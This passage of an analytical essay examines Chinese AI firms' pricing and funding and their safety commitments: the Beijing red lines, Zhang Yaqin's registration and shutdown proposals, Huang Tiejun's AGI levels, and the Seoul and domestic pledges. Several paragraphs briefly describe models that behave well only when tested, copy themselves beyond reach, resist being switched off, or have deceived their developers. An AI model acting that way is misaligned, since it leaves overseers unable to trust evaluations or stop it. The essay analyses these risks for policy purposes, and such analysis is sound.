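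Better models seem to be the main cause. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April and K3 in July. K3 came close to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Moonshot raised $3.5 billion soon afterwards, against a target of $1 billion to $2 billion, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). The valuation was US$35 billion; the headline gives it in Singapore dollars. Moonshot charged about as much for K3 as Anthropic did for its mid-range Sonnet model, according to 钛媒体's *月之暗面已向投资人发送上市议案，预计最快六个月内在港IPO*. Two years earlier, a million tokens of Qwen-Long had cost half a yuan. Demand was so strong that Moonshot, like Zhipu, had to stop taking new subscribers for a while.

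Its sales are still small relative to its valuation. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) passed $100 million in early March and $300 million in mid-June, so the July investors valued the company at more than a hundred times the June figure. 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026) cautions that ARR can mean either income from continuing subscriptions or recent sales scaled up to a year. Zhipu reported an ARR of $1.6 billion for August, after actual sales of only about $142 million in the first half.

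Moonshot also published K3's weights on 27 July, ten days after the launch, which lets other companies run the model and compete with Moonshot on price. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in DigiChina's *Forum* that the rising cost of training will tempt Chinese firms to keep their models closed and charge for them. Moonshot has sought a middle way by asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a 30% share of what they charge for the model, Tencent Tech reported on 31 August. Zhipu has also signed revenue-sharing agreements with cloud companies. These arrangements loosely resemble what Yang proposed in 2024, but the model maker's share is based on what the cloud company charges rather than on the value the customer gets from the model.

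### Whose expectation came closest

Yang came closest on how a model company could escape the price war. Zhipu and Moonshot were able to charge more in 2026 because their models could do longer and harder work, especially programming, and because good substitutes were in short supply, a condition his argument left out. Yang also suggested charging for results, which has yet to become the normal way of selling a model.

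As Li expected, the price of a given level of ability has kept falling. In August 2026, Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, said the industry would have two price curves. Prices would fall for abilities that many models already have, but companies could charge more for models that can do new kinds of task or succeed much more often. Li's expectation of profits has not come true at Zhipu, though he gave no date for it.

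Zhang's prediction that the price war would not last was partly right. Zhipu stopped selling at a loss on each request, but Chinese rivals cut prices again when DeepSeek released its V4 model in 2026. Xiaomi's cut was 99%, and eWeek's *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China’s AI Rivals to Slash Prices* reports doubts about whether it could sustain that without more paying customers. Wang's forecast is the hardest to check, because firms seldom announce a decision not to train a model. The clearest cases of retreat are 01.AI and Wang's own company, both of which had been sellers.

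## What the speakers said about safety, and what their companies did

The published reports of the June 2024 dialogue quote none of the four chief executives on safety. The only evidence of their views is what they said and signed elsewhere, and for three of the four there is very little of it.

Other people at the conference did raise safety. Sun reported in *China’s RealAI Launches World’s First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool* (2024) that Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, said people had to think about catastrophes as well as bias, false information and lost jobs. Zhang added that clear goals, money and action mattered more than the many statements and petitions. Huang Tiejun, the current chairman, said AI had entered a highly risky phase.

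"Safety" here covers at least three problems that need different remedies. The first is harmful content, such as a faked video of an election candidate. The second is misuse, where a person gets a model to help with a crime or a weapon. The third is loss of control, where a system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. Filtering a chatbot's answers helps with harmful content and a little with misuse, but does almost nothing about loss of control. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a company that promises AI *anquan* may mainly have data protection in mind.

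### The red lines that Zhang Peng signed

On 10 and 11 March 2024, scientists and officials met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. Twenty-four people signed a statement there, including Hinton and two other Turing Award winners, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, gives the five red lines:

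- copying or improving itself autonomously
- seeking power
- helping to develop weapons, including biological and chemical ones
- cyberattacks
- deception

The list doesn't include harmful content. Help with weapons is mostly a misuse problem, self-copying and power-seeking are loss-of-control problems, and a cyberattack could be either, depending on whether a person ordered it. Deception matters partly because it can make tests for the other four unreliable. Developers test a model to find out whether it would cross a line, and they learn very little from a good result if the model behaves well only when it notices a test.

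The signatories wanted governments to register large training runs and wanted researchers to develop ways to measure whether a model had crossed a line. They also called for more than a third of AI research and development money to go to safety.

*International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Zhang Peng of Zhipu among the signatories for the Beijing meeting, but not for the earlier one near Oxford or the later one in Venice. Concordia AI thought his signature and that of Li Hang of ByteDance were notable because neither had expressed much concern about frontier risks before, but it added that the signatures did not commit either company to any concrete measure. The statement is therefore decent evidence of what Zhang Peng was willing to say in public three months before the BAAI dialogue, but weak evidence of what Zhipu would do.

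### Zhang Yaqin's proposals

Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua signed too, and his published proposals are much more detailed than anything the four chief executives signed. He co-founded the dialogues in 2023, and in May 2024 he co-wrote an article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. Tsinghua SPPM's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024) translated the article into Chinese.

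In a 2024 essay on Tsinghua AIR's website, Zhang divides the risks by where they arise. The first are risks to information, such as the imitation of Biden and Trump during the American election. As AI spreads to machines and living bodies, a model that escapes control or falls into the wrong hands could do far more damage, particularly in finance, military systems and decision-making. The last is a risk to human survival, which he compares with nuclear weapons and pandemics. He disagrees with engineers who want to finish the technology before governments regulate it, because he thinks it may be too late by then.

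He proposes responses to this in that essay and in his paper of 6 June 2024. Ordinary models would need little supervision. Frontier models, in which he includes OpenAI's video generator Sora, would be evaluated and limited in where they could be used, with strict standards in medicine and driving. Companies would label AI-generated content as they label advertisements. Every robot or software agent would belong to a named person or company, so that somebody is answerable when it goes wrong. He also wants countries to coordinate their rules and technical standards.

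The stronger proposals concern registration and shutdown. Developers would have to register any system above a certain level of capability. The requirement would cover building, selling and using the system, as well as open-source copies and models that other people derive from it. Zhang's reason is that governments can't currently see new risks coming. A regulator has to know a model exists before it can ask how the developer tested it, though registration alone doesn't make the model safer.

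A regulator could set the threshold by computing power, which is easy to measure and which a developer knows before training starts. But the Tsinghua work on capability density found that a given ability needs a smaller model every year, so a fixed limit on computing would gradually let more capable models through. Zhang's threshold avoids this because it is based on capability, but nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists, and then everyone has to agree on the tests.

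Zhang wants a fast and safe procedure for shutting down a system that crosses a red line and all its copies at once, and wants governments to maintain that ability together. This is possible for a model that runs only in its developer's data centres, but close to impossible for one whose weights are public, because the developer doesn't know who has them. If Kimi K3, whose weights are public, crossed a red line, Moonshot could turn off its own service and ask Microsoft, Amazon and Google to do the same, but it couldn't shut down a copy on a private server. ModelBest's models present a similar problem, since one of their selling points is that they work offline.

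Open models also have safety advantages, because outside researchers can inspect them. Zhang Hongjiang gave this as a reason for supporting them in March 2024, though he also wanted every future model to pass a safety certification. If a model can't be recalled, it has to be checked before release. BAAI said it planned to open its own Emu 3 gradually after safety evaluations. The Chinese legal scholars who drafted a national AI law, also in March 2024, took the opposite approach to Zhang Yaqin. Their draft would have required registration and yearly tests for "critical" systems but exempted free open-source models from the law altogether.

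Zhang Yaqin's red lines also conflict somewhat with his forecasts. One line forbids a system to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Earlier in the same paper, he looks forward to agents that write code and, to a high degree, iterate on, upgrade and optimise themselves. The two are compatible if a person approves each step, but it isn't obvious what counts as approval. Suppose a company approves a month-long training run in which a model writes its own exercises, marks them and learns from the results. Nobody has separately approved what the model teaches itself in the third week. Most of the routes to AGI that the speakers favoured involve some version of this, so the line needs much more exact wording before it could stop anything.

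### How much 10% would cost

Zhang asked companies, state foundations and research institutes to put at least 10% of what they invest in large models into research on AI risks. This would include policy research and technical work, such as making models easier to interpret, and he wanted engineers to start immediately. Zhang Hongjiang suggested 10% or 15%, and noted that makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95% of their research money on safety. Concordia AI observed that both men had asked for one-third in statements they signed.

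Zhipu spent 2.1 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to its accounts. Zhang Yaqin's proposed 10% would have been 210 million yuan, most of Zhipu's gross profit for the period, and the share in the Beijing statement would have been about 700 million. Zhipu could take the 10% from its existing budget, but it would then have 10% less to spend on its next model than an equally funded rival that ignored the proposal, and companies that fall behind have to compete on price. A company might therefore sincerely support the proposal but not want to be the first to adopt it.

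That is a reason to make the 10% share compulsory for everyone. But Zhang doesn't say who would enforce it, and an enforcer would have to decide what counts as safety work. Work that stops a model from making things up helps both safety and sales, so a company could reach 10% by relabelling what it already does.

### Huang Tiejun's levels

Huang told the June 2024 conference that dealing with the risks required classifying AGI into five levels. Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026) describes the version he gave two years later, which includes a Level 0 below the five. "Now" in the table means June 2026.

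| Level | The AI | What it means for people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thinks less well than people | Misuse and abuse by other people; already past |
| 1 | Thinks better than people | A choice between "lying flat" and "rational trust"; happening now |
| 2 | Also outdoes people physically | People can no longer control it by physical means; around 2035 |
| 3 | Becomes conscious as perception and thought combine | The "rise of the machines" |
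| 4 | Becomes aware of itself | Humans may become a lesser species |
| 5 | Leaves human knowledge and the design of the brain behind | It may explore the universe alone |

At Level 0 the danger comes from people, so laws and filters are reasonable responses. The concern at Level 1 is "lying flat", Chinese slang for giving up the struggle to get ahead. If a system reasons better than the person using it, that person can't easily check its work and may stop thinking. Huang's alternative, rational trust, presumably means relying on the system where there is evidence that it is reliable. Collecting such evidence is a large part of safety research.

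Huang places the loss of physical control at Level 2, and his date for it is close to Zhang Yaqin's for capable robots. But a system can escape human control without a body. Self-copying is the first of the Beijing red lines, and a program that can copy itself to other computers might be very hard to switch off while still at Level 1. The levels help show how the danger shifts from the user to the system, but they are less useful for judging when to worry.

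From Level 3 up, the scheme depends on machine consciousness, for which there is no accepted test. The Beijing statement is more practical, because people can at least try to test whether a model copies itself or lies about its abilities. A system also doesn't have to be conscious to be dangerous. It could cause a disaster by pursuing a badly chosen goal and resisting being switched off because that would get in the way.

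### What the companies signed

Of the four companies, Zhipu has the longest record on safety. It was one of sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The signatories promised responsible governance and transparency, a framework for measuring the risks of their frontier models, and clear procedures for reducing those risks. Zhang Peng said at the time that advanced technology brings an important responsibility to ensure AI safety. This very general statement is the closest any of the four speakers came to a remark about safety in the weeks around the dialogue.

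On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies endorsed a domestic set of commitments from the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) calls them the strongest collective position Chinese industry had taken on AI safety. The companies agreed to fund dedicated safety teams and to test their models, including by red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also promised to protect data and infrastructure better, to be more open to outside oversight, and to research frontier safety, especially for agents and robots.

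Zhipu signed, as did DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. Concordia AI names only eight of the seventeen signatories. Moonshot, Baichuan and ModelBest are not among them, so it is unclear whether those three signed.

The Chinese commitments overlap with the Seoul ones on transparency and research. The main difference is that the Seoul text puts more weight on thresholds, the points at which a risk becomes too serious to accept. Thresholds help outsiders check whether a company has kept its commitments. If a company promises not to release a model that gives real help with a biological weapon, a test of a released model can show that it broke its word. A promise to have a safety team is easy to keep and commits the company to little when the team finds a problem.

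The thin public record of the other three companies matters most for Moonshot, because its K3 model came close to the best American models and anybody can download it. It matters less for Baichuan, which has turned to medicine, where a wrong answer to a patient is a more pressing danger than a model that escapes control. It also matters less for ModelBest, whose models are small, though small models are quickly becoming more capable.

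### Whether voluntary promises lead to rules

The obvious criticism of these documents is that none of them is binding. No regulator can fine Zhipu for ignoring the Beijing statement, and neither the Seoul nor the Chinese commitments have an enforcement mechanism. A company can gain good publicity by signing and then cut its safety team a few months later.

Concordia AI accepts the criticism but argues that a shared statement can give governments a basis for agreeing on red lines and then writing the tests and standards to apply them. The December commitments show how this might work in China. The trade body behind them works closely with a think tank under the industry ministry, which asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and the data they use for evaluations, and planned to turn the answers into a list of best practices. Later in March, a technical committee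 that the ministry had set up published draft plans to complete standards on risk classification, interpretability and agent safety in two to three years.

China's cybersecurity standards committee had already published a draft list of standards in January 2025. It included some approved standards on the use of AI for cyberattacks, others not yet approved, and plans for new ones on loss of control. It also proposed a guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control, although Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it.

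None of this proves that the promises led to the standards. According to the review of 2024 in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, Premier Li Qiang called human control over AI a red line at Davos in January, two months before the scientists met in Beijing. In July, the Communist Party's leadership linked AI safety to national security. Officials may have been moving toward standards anyway, and the companies may have signed because they saw this. Even so, the reports to the think tank would give the people writing the standards some idea of what companies could do.

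Meanwhile, the scientists issued another statement in Shanghai in July 2025, calling on governments and researchers to ensure the alignment and human control of advanced systems. They pointed to evidence that existing models had deceived their developers, as Gu reported in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (2025). Zhang Yaqin attended the next meeting, held in London in April 2026, which focused on misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports the participants' warning that groups with limited technical skill could gain some of a state's cyberattack abilities within a year. The standards on agents and risk classification planned by the industry ministry's committee may still be unfinished by then, since they are due between the spring of 2027 and the spring of 2028.
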